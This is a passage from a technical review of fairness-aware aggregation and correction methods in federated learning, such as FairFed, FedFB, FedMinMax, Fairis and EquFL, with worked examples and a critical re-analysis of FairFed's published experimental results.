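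The server could also judge the clients against data that it trusts. Wu, Curtis and Robinson (2026), in *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning*, let the server use such data to learn each client's weight. Their unreliable clients may be malicious, careless or poorly connected, and the method still worked when more than half of the clients were unreliable. Each client sends the server a processed dataset in a single round, so the method would need changes before it could replace FairFed's rule.

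It also requires a small trusted sample from each client's population, for example one 0.5% the size of the client's dataset. Wu and colleagues call this requirement a limitation. For the three banks this would be 50 records, about five of them from women who would repay. The server would also have to hold individual records, including the sensitive attribute, which FairFed was designed to avoid.

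## Other ways for the server to reduce group disparities

In FairFed, the server changes only the weight of each client's model in the average. Other methods reweight records or groups during training, add a correction to the merged update, or adjust the finished model's decisions. Some of these methods can remove disparities that no choice of client weights could.

### How far client weights can reach

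In the bank example, women make up 33% of the people at Bank 1 who would repay, 43% at Bank 2 and 67% at Bank 3. Changing the banks' weights is roughly like training on a different population, but women's share of the people who would repay in that population must lie between 33% and 67%. If the share were 33% at every bank, no choice of weights would change it. In general, client weights ω_k give group a the weight

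μ_a = Σ_k ω_k Pr(A=a | C=k).

Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Federating for Learning Group Fair Models*, applied this formula to agnostic federated learning, which trains for the worst mixture of clients. They proved that agnostic federated learning also finds the best model for the worst-off group if some mixture of clients has the group proportions needed to find that model. This condition holds if each group has a client with only that group's records. The proof assumes that a group's records follow the same distribution at every client.

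The paper that introduced FedMinMax compares it with agnostic federated learning and FedAvg on artificial data with two groups and 40 clients. It measures error by the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. When every client had records from both groups, the worst-off group's score was 0.485 with agnostic federated learning, 0.487 with FedAvg, and 0.451 with FedMinMax, which weights groups directly. When each client had records from only one group, agnostic federated learning also reached 0.451.

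The formula holds for any client weights, including those FairFed chooses by a different rule. Local debiasing avoids the limit because it changes how much each group counts within a client, which helps explain why FairFed relies on it so heavily.

### Weights for records

Global reweighting uses the Kamiran and Calders formula, but with counts from the whole federation. *Mitigating Bias in Federated Learning* (Abay et al., 2020) proposes a version in which each client sends the server a noisy count of its records for every combination of group and outcome. The server adds up the counts, calculates one weight per combination and sends these weights to the clients, which apply them in local training. The server then merges the clients' models with FedAvg's aggregation weights.

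Suppose all the men in the follow-up program attend one clinic and all the women another. Local reweighting would change nothing at either clinic. With the combined counts (400 of 1,000 men and 100 of 500 women need follow-up), and ignoring the noise, the weights are:

| | Need follow-up | Do not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| Men | 0.83 | 1.11 |

In the weighted data, a third of each group needs follow-up, so group and outcome are independent.

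The server calculates these weights once, before training, from the labels alone. Global reweighting therefore adds little overhead, but the server cannot respond if the model still turns out to be unfair. The method corrects the data rather than the model's true positive rates.

### Weights for groups that follow the model

FedFB, which Zeng, Chen and Lee introduced in *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning* (2021), updates the weights during training. It adapts FairBatch, one of the local methods that Ezzeldin and colleagues combined with FairFed, so that the server sets the group weights for every client. For equal opportunity, let L_0 and L_1 be the average losses of the positives in groups A=0 and A=1 over all clients, and let p be the share of all records that are positives. In its simplest form, the objective is

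minimize over w: λ L_0(w) + (p − λ) L_1(w) + the usual loss on the negatives.

If λ is the share of all records that are positives from group A=0, this is ordinary training. After a round, the server compares the two losses and takes a small step of size α towards the group that is doing worse:

new λ = old λ + α × sign(L_0 − L_1).

Among the banks' records, 10% are women who would repay and 15% are men who would repay, so λ starts at 0.10 and p is 0.25. If the women's loss is higher and α is 0.01, λ becomes 0.11. In the next round, every bank counts each woman who would repay 1.10 times and each man who would repay 0.93 times. The server keeps adjusting λ until the losses are about equal or λ reaches 0 or p. Equal losses do not guarantee equal true positive rates, because a loss also depends on how confident the model is, but the gap in losses and the gap in true positive rates usually move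 together.

Zeng and colleagues designed FedFB to imitate fair training on pooled data. Their theoretical analysis showed that correcting each client's training separately and merging the results with FedAvg gives a worse trade-off between fairness and accuracy than fair training on pooled data. Yu and colleagues later credited FedFB with a theoretical guarantee, while Duan and colleagues listed it among methods that lack convergence guarantees and cannot enforce a precise level of fairness. Both descriptions can be right, because an analysis of what federated training can achieve does not show that FedFB's own updates converge.

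FedMinMax also weights groups, but its goal is to make the worst-off group's loss as small as possible:

minimize over w the maximum over μ of Σ_a μ_a L_a(w),

where L_a is group a's average loss over all clients and the group weights μ_a are positive and add up to 1. This is the objective of agnostic federated learning with groups in place of clients. A round has four steps:

1. The server sends out the global model and a record weight for each group, which is μ_a divided by the group's share of all records.
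2. Each client makes a single adjustment to the model using all its records, with these weights.
3. Each client sends back its copy and the received model's average loss on each of its groups.
4. The server averages the copies with FedAvg's weights n_k/n. It then adds a multiple of each group's loss to that group's μ_a and shifts the results so that they add up to 1 again.

For example, women are a third of the patients in the follow-up program, so their μ starts at 0.333 and the men's at 0.667. Suppose the women's loss is 0.5, the men's is 0.3 and the multiple is 0.5. Adding half of each group's loss to its μ gives 0.583 and 0.817, which total 1.4. Subtracting 0.2 from each brings the total back to 1 and leaves 0.383 and 0.617. In the next round, a woman's record has a weight of 1.15 and a man's has a weight of 0.925.

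Papadaki and colleagues proved that FedMinMax produces the same model as the equivalent method on pooled records, given the same starting point and step sizes. Any convergence guarantee for the pooled method therefore also applies to FedMinMax. The proof requires every client to take part in each round and make only one update, which gives up the communication savings that made FedAvg attractive.

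Protecting the worst-off group can make results worse for other groups. In the artificial-data test where clients had both groups, FedMinMax improved the worse-off group's Brier score from FedAvg's 0.487 to 0.451 but worsened the other group's from 0.214 to 0.31. The tradeoff was much better in a test on photographs of clothing, with the ten types of clothing as the groups. When every client had all types, the score for shirts, the hardest type, improved from 0.492 to 0.307, while the score for T-shirts worsened only from 0.243 to 0.261. FedMinMax is not designed to make groups equal, so it can finish with a large gap between them if nothing more can be done for the worse-off one.

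### Other rules for weighting clients

Fair-FATE and *Fairis* keep FairFed's basic approach, in which fairness decides how much each client's update counts, but they measure fairness differently.

In Fair-FATE, which Salazar, Fernandes and colleagues published in 2023, the server tests each client's copy of the model on a small validation set. It combines the updates from clients whose copies are at least as fair as the current global model, giving the fairer ones more weight. It then adds the result to a running average of the fair updates from earlier rounds, called the momentum, which smooths out updates that push the model in different directions from one round to the next. The new global model combines the momentum with the ordinary average of all clients' updates, and the momentum's share grows as training continues.

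Clients send the server no information about their groups and no fairness score, so a dishonest client cannot misreport one. However, the server needs labelled records that include the sensitive attribute and represent the whole population. It must also see each client's copy of the model separately, which rules out secure aggregation. If every client's copy is biased against women, the server can only build its update from the least biased ones.

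The server in *Fairis* uses the size F_k of the EOD that each client measures on its own records, and sets

ω_k = (η − F_k) / Σ_j (η − F_j).

The setting η must be greater than 1, which keeps every client's weight positive because F_k is at most 1. It is unrelated to the mixing parameter in FairFed's accuracy variant. The paper works through three clients with scores of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18 and η = 1.01. The differences η − F_k are 0.16, 0.79 and 0.83, which add up to 1.78, so the weights are 0.090, 0.444 and 0.466. With η = 1.32, the other value tested, the weights would be 0.173, 0.406 and 0.421. As η grows, the weights approach an equal share for every client, so bias is penalized less. The paper recommends values up to (K+1)/K, which is 1.33 for three clients and 1.1 for ten.

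The formula ignores the number of records, so a small fair client can end up with more influence than a large one. For the three banks, with scores of 0.20, 0.10 and 0, it would give weights of 0.297, 0.333 and 0.370. Bank 3 would have the largest weight with a tenth of the records. A second version multiplies each difference by the client's number of records:

ω_k = n_k (η − F_k) / Σ_j n_j (η − F_j).

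| Weights in the first round | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| FairFed, β = 1 | 0.607 | 0.347 | 0.047 |
| Fairis, η = 1.01 | 0.297 | 0.333 | 0.370 |
| Fairis with record counts, η = 1.01 | 0.565 | 0.317 | 0.117 |

FairFed and *Fairis* change the weight of Bank 3, where the model treats women and men equally, in opposite directions. The version with record counts stays close to FedAvg because the scores differ little. When all scores are equal, it is the same as FedAvg, while the basic version gives every client the same weight.

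The *Fairis* paper proves that a client's weight falls whenever its own score rises and the other scores stay the same. The same holds for the total weight of a minority of clients that work together. A hostile client could still offset a low weight by making its update ten times as large, so the server shrinks any update whose length exceeds a limit C. Client k, with weight ω_k, can then move the global model by at most ω_k C in a round. The researchers set C so that about 90% of honest updates in a trial run fell below it. In the main runs, the limit shortened 9% to 31% of honest updates, depending on the configuration.

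These guarantees hold only if clients report their scores honestly. Since the weights depend only on differences between clients, the rule also "cannot manufacture fairness absent from every client", according to the paper.

### A correction to the update

As long as the weights are positive, an average lies within the range of the clients' copies. If a parameter is 0.5, 0.8 and 1.4 in the three banks' copies, no set of weights can make it 0.4 or 1.5. EquFL, the method of Yu and colleagues, can go beyond this range because the server adds an update of its own:

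new w = w − s × (G + γ g_0).

Here G is the merged client update, s is the step size, g_0 is the server's correction and γ sets its strength. The correction is the gradient of a fairness loss, so subtracting it moves the model in the direction that reduces that loss fastest. For equalized odds with two groups, the fairness loss is the absolute difference between the groups' average losses among people with Y=1, plus the same absolute difference among people with Y=0.

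To calculate this loss, the server needs records from both groups. It has none, so it makes artificial ones from the global models of earlier rounds:

1. The server saves the global model from each of the first rounds and starts with arbitrary artificial records.
2. It picks two saved models, one earlier and one later.
3. It trains the earlier model on the artificial records for a set number of steps.
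4. It measures how far the result is from the later model and changes the artificial records to reduce that distance.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times with other pairs of models.

Artificial records that reproduce the course of training should resemble the clients' data in the ways that matter for training. In the experiments, the server collected models during the first half of the rounds, then built 1,000 artificial records and applied the correction in the second half. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the saved models and artificial records took up 450 megabytes.

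The clients do the same work as under FedAvg and send no fairness measurements. The correction also does not depend on how the server merges the clients' updates. In a task that predicts income from census data, the server replaced the weighted average with a median, a common defense against malicious clients, and the correction reduced the equalized-odds disparity between men and women from 0.061 to 0.037.

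The artificial records contain only the model's inputs and a label, and Yu and colleagues treat the sensitive attribute as one of those inputs. If a bank removed sex from the inputs, the records would not indicate sex, and the server would have no groups to compare. Another weakness is that EquFL's calibration loss covers people whose true label is positive, not those the model selects, so the server is optimizing for something closer to equal opportunity.

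The proofs cover a simpler setting than the experiments. They assume that the server already holds a separate dataset and that losses are strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), which is not true of neural networks. They also shrink γ towards zero during training, which lets the model converge to FedAvg's optimum, whereas the experiments kept γ at 1. The proof that fairness improves compares a single step with the correction to a single step without it, both from the same model. It also requires the artificial records to give nearly the same fairness gradient as the real ones, which the server cannot check.

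### Correcting decisions after training

The server can also leave training unchanged and adjust the finished model's predictions. Duan and colleagues first train a model with FedAvg. Each client then counts its records in each combination of group and true outcome, and how many of those the model classifies correctly. It sends these counts to the server once, as shares of its records.

From these figures, the server works out how often a corrected model should be right for each group at each client. Let t_ak be the corrected true positive rate for group a at client k, and s_ak the corrected true negative rate. Let u_ak and v_ak be the shares of all records that are positives and negatives from that group at that client. For equal opportunity, the server solves

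maximize Σ (u_ak t_ak + v_ak s_ak) over all groups a and clients k,

subject to

- |Σ_k (q_0k t_0k − q_1k t_1k)| ≤ d
- |t_0k − t_1k| ≤ d_k for every client k.

The sum to be maximized is the accuracy. As before, q_ak is the share of group a's positives that client k holds, so the first condition limits the global EOD and the second limits each client's local EOD. This is a linear program, because the accuracy and the conditions are sums of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers, so standard software solves it quickly.

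The rates must also be achievable. A client can reach a new pair of rates by sometimes following the model, sometimes saying yes regardless and sometimes saying no regardless, with fixed probabilities for each group. If it follows the model with probability b and says yes with probability c, the rates become

t_ak = b × (the model's true positive rate) + c,
s_ak = b × (the model's true negative rate) + (1 − b − c).

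At Bank 1, the model approves 60% of the women who would repay and 80% of the men who would. To raise the women's rate to 80%, the bank could follow the model for a random half of its female applicants and approve the other half automatically, since 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 = 0.80. It would also approve half of the women whom the model rightly rejects. Alternatively, it could reject a random quarter of its male applicants, lowering the men's rate to 60%. The linear program finds the combination of these changes that reduces the federation's accuracy the least.

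This gives precise control over both kinds of fairness, and Duan and colleagues measured how much each kind reduces accuracy. They used photographs of skin lesions with four diagnoses, divided among five clients by patients' age. FedAvg's accuracy was 75.4%, and the largest difference between men and women in the rate of correct diagnosis was 0.198 over all records. Limiting only global disparity reduced this difference to 0.048 and accuracy to 74.9%. Limiting local disparity as well lowered accuracy to 69.4%, so nearly all of the loss in this federation came from requiring fairness at each client.

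The method discloses more than FairFed because the server receives each client's figures for each group. But clients send them only once, so noise for differential privacy does not have to cover many rounds. Without noise, the method reduced the global SPD on Adult from FedAvg's 0.215 to 0.015. With a strict privacy setting (ε = 0.05), it still reduced SPD to 0.072, at about the same accuracy.

Random decisions are harder to defend, because two women with identical applications to Bank 1 could get different answers. The linear program also treats everyone the model rejects the same way, even if some barely missed the threshold.

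*FedFACT* uses the model's predicted probabilities instead of random choices. Its version for models that are already trained sets one penalty for global disparity, shared by all clients, and a separate penalty for local disparity at each client. A client adjusts each person's predicted probabilities according to the penalties and the person's group, then chooses the outcome with the highest adjusted value. With two outcomes, this gives each group at each client its own decision threshold. For example, a bank might approve men whose predicted probability of repaying is above 0.50 and women for whom it is above 0.44. Compared with a threshold of 0.50 for everyone, this changes the decision only for women between 0.44 and 0.50.

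The server and clients find the Lagrange multipliers for the fairness limits in a few rounds of communication, without changing the model. Each client updates its local multipliers on its own records and sends the server a number for each global limit, showing which way the shared multiplier should move. The server averages these numbers and sends out the updated multipliers. *FedFACT* proves that decision rules of this form lose the least possible accuracy for the chosen limits, if the predicted probabilities are correct. It also proves that a slightly smoothed version of the search for the multipliers is convex, so by an existing result the error after T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

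A disparity limit that holds for the clients' existing records can fail for new people. In a test on COMPAS with two clients and limits of at most 0.01, the statistical parity difference (SPD) on test records was 0.014 overall but 0.064 at the worse client.

A second version of *FedFACT* works during training. It uses similar penalties to set how much each kind of mistake counts in the clients' losses, and each client ends up with a personal model combined with the shared one. Unlike a change of threshold, this version can also correct what the model learns from its inputs, but it requires more computation.

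### Which disparities each method can remove

Suppose every hospital has patients in the proportions of the follow-up table, and the model has an EOD of −0.20 at each. All the gaps in FairFed are then zero and all the scores in *Fairis* are equal, so neither rule favors any hospital for being fairer. FedFB and FedMinMax can still increase the weight of women's records at every hospital. EquFL can move the model in a direction that no hospital's update provided, and the linear program can correct the decisions at every hospital. Local debiasing can also help, because each hospital can find the whole disparity in its own records. Choosing a correction that targets the right metric matters more here than what the server contributes.

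Local debiasing is much weaker in the federation where Client 1 accepts everyone and Client 2 rejects everyone. Every local EOD is 0, so *Fairis* has no local disparity to correct, and FairFed's gaps are equal for both clients. A method that adds up each group's results over all clients can detect the disparity. The model rejects 99 of the 100 positives from group A=0 and only one of the 100 from group A=1, so under FedFB the loss for group A=0 would be much higher and its weight would increase. Client 2 holds nearly all of that group's positives, so the new weights would push the model to accept more people there. The linear program and *FedFACT* would also address this disparity, through their global limits. EquFL may do so too, depending on whether the artificial records preserve the difference between the two clients.

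A single shared model cannot solve a third kind of problem, in which each client must satisfy statistical parity on its own records. In *pFedFair*, Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025) proved that the most accurate fair rule can differ between clients even if the same inputs lead to the same outcome everywhere.

Suppose a company has two branches with 100 applicants each, and at both branches 40% of the men and 20% of the women are qualified. The first branch has 90 male applicants and 10 female applicants, and the second has 10 male and 90 female. The first branch can equalize selection rates with the fewest mistakes by selecting 40% of both groups, which means accepting two unqualified women. The second can do so by selecting 20% of both groups, which means rejecting two qualified men. If both branches had to select 40% of each group, the first would still make two mistakes, but the second would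 make 18.

Changing client weights, group weights or the update still produces one model for everyone. If the branch cannot be inferred from that model's inputs, the model cannot avoid the extra mistakes. The linear program and *FedFACT* can give each branch its own decision rule. So can pFedFair, in which each client trains a personal model with a fairness penalty and keeps it close to the shared one. With separate rules, two people with identical applications may get different answers at different branches.

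Corrections after training also have a practical drawback, because the client must know each person's group when it makes a decision. The other methods need this information only for training and testing, unless the model uses it as an input. Article 4a of the AI Act requires data on race to be deleted once the bias has been corrected, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that needs the race of every new customer. However, clients that cannot change their training software can still use these corrections, as well as Fairis and EquFL, and none of these methods needs representative data at the server.

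| Method | What the server adjusts | What clients disclose about groups | Does client training change? | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFed | Client weights | Sums over all clients only | Not by the rule itself, but it relies on local debiasing | Nothing about fairness or convergence |
| Global reweighting | Record weights, once | Noisy counts by group and outcome | Yes, weighted records | Group and outcome are independent in the weighted data (without noise) |
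| FedFB | Group weights, during training | Each group's loss | Yes, weighted groups | Limits of merging separately corrected models, not convergence |
| FedMinMax | Group weights, during training | Each group's loss | Yes, weighted groups and one step per round | Same model as the equivalent pooled method |
| Fair-FATE | Client weights and momentum | Nothing, but the server needs validation data with the attribute | No | No convergence guarantee |
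| Fairis | Client weights | Each client's absolute EOD | No | Positive weights, and less influence for more biased clients if scores are honest |
| EquFL | The merged update | Nothing beyond the model updates | No | Convergence to FedAvg's optimum, and a lower fairness loss in each single step, under strong assumptions |
| Linear program | Predictions, by random changes | Correct decisions and record shares by group and outcome, once | No | The most accurate mix of the model's decisions and fixed answers within the chosen limits |
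| FedFACT, after training | Predictions, by group and client | Numbers for updating the shared price, every round | No | Least possible loss of accuracy if the predicted probabilities are correct, and convergence of the prices |

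## FairFed's own experiments against FedAvg

The evidence that FairFed makes a model fairer comes from experiments, since no theorem shows it. Ezzeldin and colleagues used two benchmark datasets that they divided artificially among clients, and two with natural divisions, one by US state and the other by group of hospital workers. FairFed with local reweighting had an EOD closer to zero than plain FedAvg in every test they tabulated. The gain varied greatly, and much of it came from the reweighting.

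### The benchmark tests

In the benchmark tests, the clients train a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. On Adult's 32,561 records, it uses twelve inputs to predict whether a person has a high income, and the groups are men and women. On COMPAS, it predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, using inputs such as age and the number of earlier offenses. The 6,167 defendants were screened in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and the groups are white and non-white people.

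In most runs, five clients train together and make one pass over their records per round. Each result is the average of 20 runs with different random seeds. For each method, the researchers kept the settings, such as the learning rate, that gave the best EOD. If they chose these settings using the same records they report results on, every method looks somewhat fairer than it would on new data, and methods with more settings to try benefit most.

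The Dirichlet split divides women and men among the clients separately and ignores everything else about a person, so the women at any client are a random sample of all the women, and the men are a random sample of all the men. A given model should therefore have about the same true positive rate for women at every client, and likewise for men. Each local EOD then differs from the global EOD only by chance, however small α is.

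In these tests, a client's fairness gap mostly reflects how few people it has from its smaller group. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the local EOD in the Adult split with α = 0.1 was about 0.16 at the smallest client and 0.09 at the largest. With α = 10, it was below 0.05 at every client. FairFed's rule would tend to reduce the weight of clients whose group mix is too lopsided for a reliable local correction. That could be useful, but the rule is meant to detect clients where the model actually treats groups differently than it does elsewhere.

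### Results on Adult and COMPAS

The table gives the average EOD, with accuracy in brackets. "Best local method" is whichever of reweighting, FairBatch and FairRep did best under FedAvg's weights. All FairFed results use β = 1.

| Method | Adult, α = 0.1 | Adult, α = 0.5 | Adult, α = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −0.174 (0.835) | −0.176 (0.835) | −0.180 (0.837) |
| Best local method, FedAvg | 0.052 (0.831) | −0.006 (0.834) | 0.014 (0.829) |
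| FedFB | −0.019 (0.825) | 0.015 (0.829) | −0.012 (0.832) |
| FairFed, reweighting | −0.017 (0.830) | 0.018 (0.832) | 0.013 (0.829) |
| FairFed, FairBatch | −0.020 (0.829) | 0.000 (0.830) | −0.004 (0.831) |

| Method | COMPAS, α = 0.1 | COMPAS, α = 0.5 | COMPAS, α = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −0.065 (0.674) | −0.067 (0.675) | −0.078 (0.675) |
| Best local method, FedAvg | −0.055 (0.666) | −0.054 (0.665) | −0.035 (0.664) |
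| FedFB | −0.062 (0.674) | −0.063 (0.675) | −0.072 (0.677) |
| FairFed, reweighting | −0.057 (0.672) | −0.053 (0.669) | −0.061 (0.673) |
| FairFed, FairBatch | −0.048 (0.659) | −0.049 (0.665) | −0.031 (0.661) |

FedAvg's EOD on Adult hardly changes with α, and on COMPAS it is slightly worse when clients are alike. Heterogeneity instead harms local debiasing. On Adult, the best local method has an EOD of 0.014 when clients are nearly identical and 0.052 when they are very different.

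On Adult, every correction in the table removes most of the disparity and lowers accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. FairFed with FairRep, which the table leaves out, does not achieve this. At α = 5,000 its EOD is −0.187, slightly worse than plain FedAvg's. FairFed's advantage over the local methods is clearest at α = 0.1. FedFB does about as well there, and at α = 0.5 and 5,000 its EOD is slightly closer to zero than that of FairFed with reweighting.

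On COMPAS, FairFed with reweighting does no better than the best local method under FedAvg at α = 0.1, 0.2, 10 and 5,000, four of the five heterogeneity levels that Ezzeldin and colleagues tested. FairFed with FairBatch beats the best local method at every level, but only by 0.003 to 0.007.

### What the aggregation rule adds

Comparing FairFed with plain FedAvg changes two things at once, the server's weights and the clients' training. To isolate the server's part, the local method has to stay the same. On Adult with α = 0.1, Ezzeldin and colleagues report these values of EOD:

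- FedAvg with ordinary training: −0.174
- FedAvg with local reweighting: −0.065
- FairFed with local reweighting: −0.017

Local reweighting alone reduces the disparity by 0.109, and FairFed's aggregation weights reduce it by another 0.048. So about 70% of the total improvement comes from the clients' reweighting and about 30% from the server's rule. The server's rule is still useful, since it removes nearly three quarters of the disparity that remains after local reweighting.

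When α is 0.5 or higher, FairFed and FedAvg give almost the same EOD with the same local reweighting, as expected from the formula when all the gaps are small. The benefit attributed to fairness-aware aggregation in the benchmark tests therefore appears mostly under extreme imbalance, such as the split in which one client has 83% of the records.

### The percentages in the text

The best-known claim about FairFed is that at α = 0.1 it improves EOD by 93% on Adult and 50% on COMPAS. The paper's own results table does not give either figure. The next table compares the percentages in the text with the reductions in the size of EOD, relative to FedAvg, calculated from the paper's table.

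| Method | Adult, text | Adult, recalculated | COMPAS, text | COMPAS, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFed | 93% | 90% at best | 50% | 43% at best |
| Best local method, FedAvg | 65% | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Global reweighting | 73% | 83% | 2% | 8% |
| FedFB | 87% | 89% | 1.5% | 5% |

(The sentence with the figures in the last row does not name a method, but its place in the text suggests FedFB.)

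Most of the errors favor FairFed. Its lead over global reweighting on Adult is 20 percentage points in the text but 7 when recalculated, and its lead over FedFB shrinks from 6 points to 1.

The "at best" reductions come from FairFed with reweighting on Adult but FairFed with FairRep on COMPAS. The FairRep combination moves EOD on COMPAS from −0.065 to 0.037, a smaller disparity that now favors group A=0 over group A=1. The reduction on COMPAS is only 12% with reweighting and 26% with FairBatch.

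Ezzeldin and colleagues report that FairFed reduces accuracy by only 0.3% on both datasets. On COMPAS, this fits FairFed with reweighting, which loses 0.2 percentage points, but FairFed with FairRep, which has the largest gain in fairness, loses 1.3 points. On Adult, FairFed with reweighting loses 0.5 points. These losses are all modest, but no single version of FairFed achieves both the large fairness gain and the small accuracy loss on COMPAS.

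### How much could be chance

The published results have no error bars. FairFed's margin over FedFB on Adult at α = 0.1 is 0.002 (0.017 against 0.019), which is hard to interpret without knowing how much the 20 runs differed.

In the published split of Adult for clients with a single group, the client records add up to 26,049, four fifths of the dataset, which suggests that the researchers held back the other 6,512 for testing. Only 961 of the 26,049 are women with high incomes, so a test set of that size would have about 240 of them. Changing the prediction for one of these women would shift their true positive rate by about 0.004, twice the 0.002 margin between FairFed and FedFB. If the model finds 60% of the high earners in each group, the standard error of EOD on one such test set is about 0.034. Averaging over 20 independent test sets would reduce it to about 0.008, still four times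 the margin. Testing both methods on the same people cancels some of this noise, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it gives no reason to rank FairFed above FedFB on Adult.

Averaging creates a second problem because EOD can be positive or negative. If half the runs ended at 0.05 and half at −0.05, the average would be 0.000 even though every model treated the groups unequally. Even a perfectly fair model would typically show an EOD of nearly 0.03 in either direction on a test set of this size. So although FairFed with FairBatch averaged 0.000 at α = 0.5, a federation that trains a single model could get an EOD further from zero. Averaging the absolute values as well would have shown how far from zero a typical model was.

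Work on non-federated training suggests that fairness can vary widely between runs. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained the same neural network 50 times on census income data. The average of the gaps in true and false positive rates varied widely between runs, while overall performance stayed fairly stable. The variation remained wide when they added reweighting or FairBatch, two of the local methods in the FairFed experiments. They traced most of it to the order of the training records, and found that predictions for under-represented groups changed most easily. The order probably matters less for logistic regression, which has a simpler training problem with a single minimum.

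In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 logistic regression models on resampled versions of the training data and repeated this for ten divisions into training and test records. On COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants was 2.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. They conclude that comparing a handful of models is unreliable, and that most common benchmarks are close to fair without any correction once researchers account for this variation. Adult was one of two exceptions. FairFed's experiments measure true positives, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But the contrast between Adult and COMPAS fits FairFed's results, in which the disparity on Adult is large enough for a correction to show clearly, and the differences on COMPAS are often under 0.01.

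### An earlier set of results

The early draft of the paper, which used the exponential weighting formula, reported quite different numbers. It compared white and non-white people on Adult and men and women on COMPAS, while the published version used sex on Adult and race on COMPAS. With the draft's groups, FedAvg's EOD on Adult was only −0.026, so there was little disparity to remove. The draft also labels the Adult split with the dominant client as a division by race, which fits group A=0's 14% share better than sex does.

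| Early draft, α = 0.1 | Adult: EOD | Accuracy | COMPAS: EOD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −0.026 | 0.827 | −0.090 | 0.660 |
| FedAvg, local reweighting | −0.023 | 0.827 | −0.086 | 0.651 |
| FairFed | −0.008 | 0.775 | −0.036 | 0.594 |

Ezzeldin and colleagues described this as an improvement of 69% on Adult and 60% on COMPAS. But accuracy fell considerably on Adult, where about 76% of people have low incomes. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would have an accuracy of 0.76 and an EOD of exactly 0, since it would find no high earners in either group. An EOD near zero therefore means little unless the model is clearly more accurate than a constant prediction. FedAvg's model beat that baseline by about 7 percentage points, and FairFed's beat it by less than 2.

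The draft left a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy to future work. The published version achieves one, losing only half a point of accuracy on Adult at the same α, but the improvement may not come entirely from the new formula because the groups also changed. When clients were nearly alike, the draft version of FairFed matched local reweighting under FedAvg almost to the third decimal place.

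### Changing β and the number of debiasing clients

On Adult, with five clients, α = 0.2 and local reweighting, raising the fairness budget β from 0.01 to 5 improved EOD and lowered accuracy, which stayed between roughly 0.82 and 0.835. Suppose a client's gap is 0.05 above the average in every round. With β = 0.01, it loses 0.01 of weight over all 20 rounds, which is hardly different from FedAvg. With β = 5, it loses 0.25 in the first round, more than the whole starting weight of an average client, so FairFed comes close to choosing which clients to keep. The test covers one dataset and one level of heterogeneity, so it gives little help in choosing β for another federation.

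FairFed also needs enough clients to correct their own training. It needed 40% of clients to reweight their data before it overtook FedAvg with local reweighting, which would be two clients in a federation of five. Ezzeldin and colleagues describe the loss of fairness as "huge" when fewer clients reweight. In a real federation, the server may not know how many clients are reweighting.

The hardest test used two all-female and three all-male clients. It also divided each group by income (α = 0.5), so clients differed in income as well as sex. FairFed reduced the disparity by 27% relative to FedAvg, compared with 15% for global reweighting, but most of it remained. If FedAvg's EOD was close to its usual −0.18 on Adult, FairFed's would have been about −0.13.

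### Income across US states

The natural divisions matter more for judging the rule than the Dirichlet splits, because in them people in the same group can differ from one client to the next. The census study treats the 50 states and Puerto Rico as clients and compares white and non-white people. It uses ACSIncome, a modern replacement for Adult with the same task, built from the 2018 American Community Survey. The dataset has 1,664,500 records, from 3,064 in Wyoming to 195,665 in California, and the white share ranges from 26% in Hawaii to 96% in Vermont.

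| Method | Accuracy | EOD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.800 | −0.062 | −0.102 |
| FedAvg, local reweighting | 0.800 | −0.066 | −0.106 |
| FairFed, local reweighting | 0.799 | −0.050 | −0.089 |

Local reweighting made both metrics slightly worse, which Ezzeldin and colleagues attribute to the differences between states. FairFed instead reduced EOD by about a fifth compared with FedAvg, with almost no loss of accuracy. The dataset is large enough that chance variation in the test set should change EOD by only a few thousandths, so the 0.012 improvement is better supported than many larger ones on the small benchmarks. It is also the clearest evidence that the server's rule can help when local debiasing does not. But about four fifths of the gap between white and non-white people remained, and the comparison does not include FedFB or global reweighting, the two methods that came closest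 to FairFed on Adult.

The study also shows how β depends on the size of the federation. Under FedAvg, the average weight of the 51 clients is just under 0.02, and Wyoming's is 0.0018. With β = 1, a gap only 0.002 above the average would remove Wyoming's entire weight in one round. California, which starts at 0.118, could keep some influence for 11 rounds with a gap 0.01 above the average. Small states would drop out first, and a few of them, such as Vermont, have too few non-white residents for a precise local EOD.

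### Stress among hospital workers

The second natural division comes from TILES, a ten-week study of volunteers at a large hospital in Los Angeles. The model uses 43 signals from wearable sensors, such as heart rate, breathing and step counts, to predict whether a nurse's stress on a given day is above that person's own average. The nurses reported their stress in daily surveys on their phones. The sensitive attribute is sex, and the three clients are occupational groups:

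| Client | Records | Women | Above-average stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses, day shift | 707 | 82% | 55% |
| Registered nurses, night shift | 609 | 77% | 43% |
| Certified nursing assistants | 244 | 61% | 35% |

FedAvg had an EOD of −0.199, the largest disparity in any of the published tests. Local reweighting reduced it to −0.064 and FairFed to 0.004. The SPD was −0.166 with FedAvg, −0.041 with local reweighting and 0.004 with FairFed. On these figures alone, this is FairFed's best result.

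The low accuracy makes this result much less impressive. Of the 1,560 records, 825 are days without above-average stress, so a model that always predicted "not stressed" would be right 53% of the time, with an EOD and SPD of exactly 0. FedAvg had an accuracy of 0.567, both with and without local reweighting, and FairFed had 0.556. (The text gives the loss as 2.6%, but a fall from 0.567 to 0.556 is 1.9%, or 1.1 percentage points.) FedAvg was only 3.8 points better than always predicting "not stressed", and FairFed lost more than a quarter of that advantage. None of these models predicts stress well enough for a hospital to use, and it is not very hard to make a nearly uninformative model fair.

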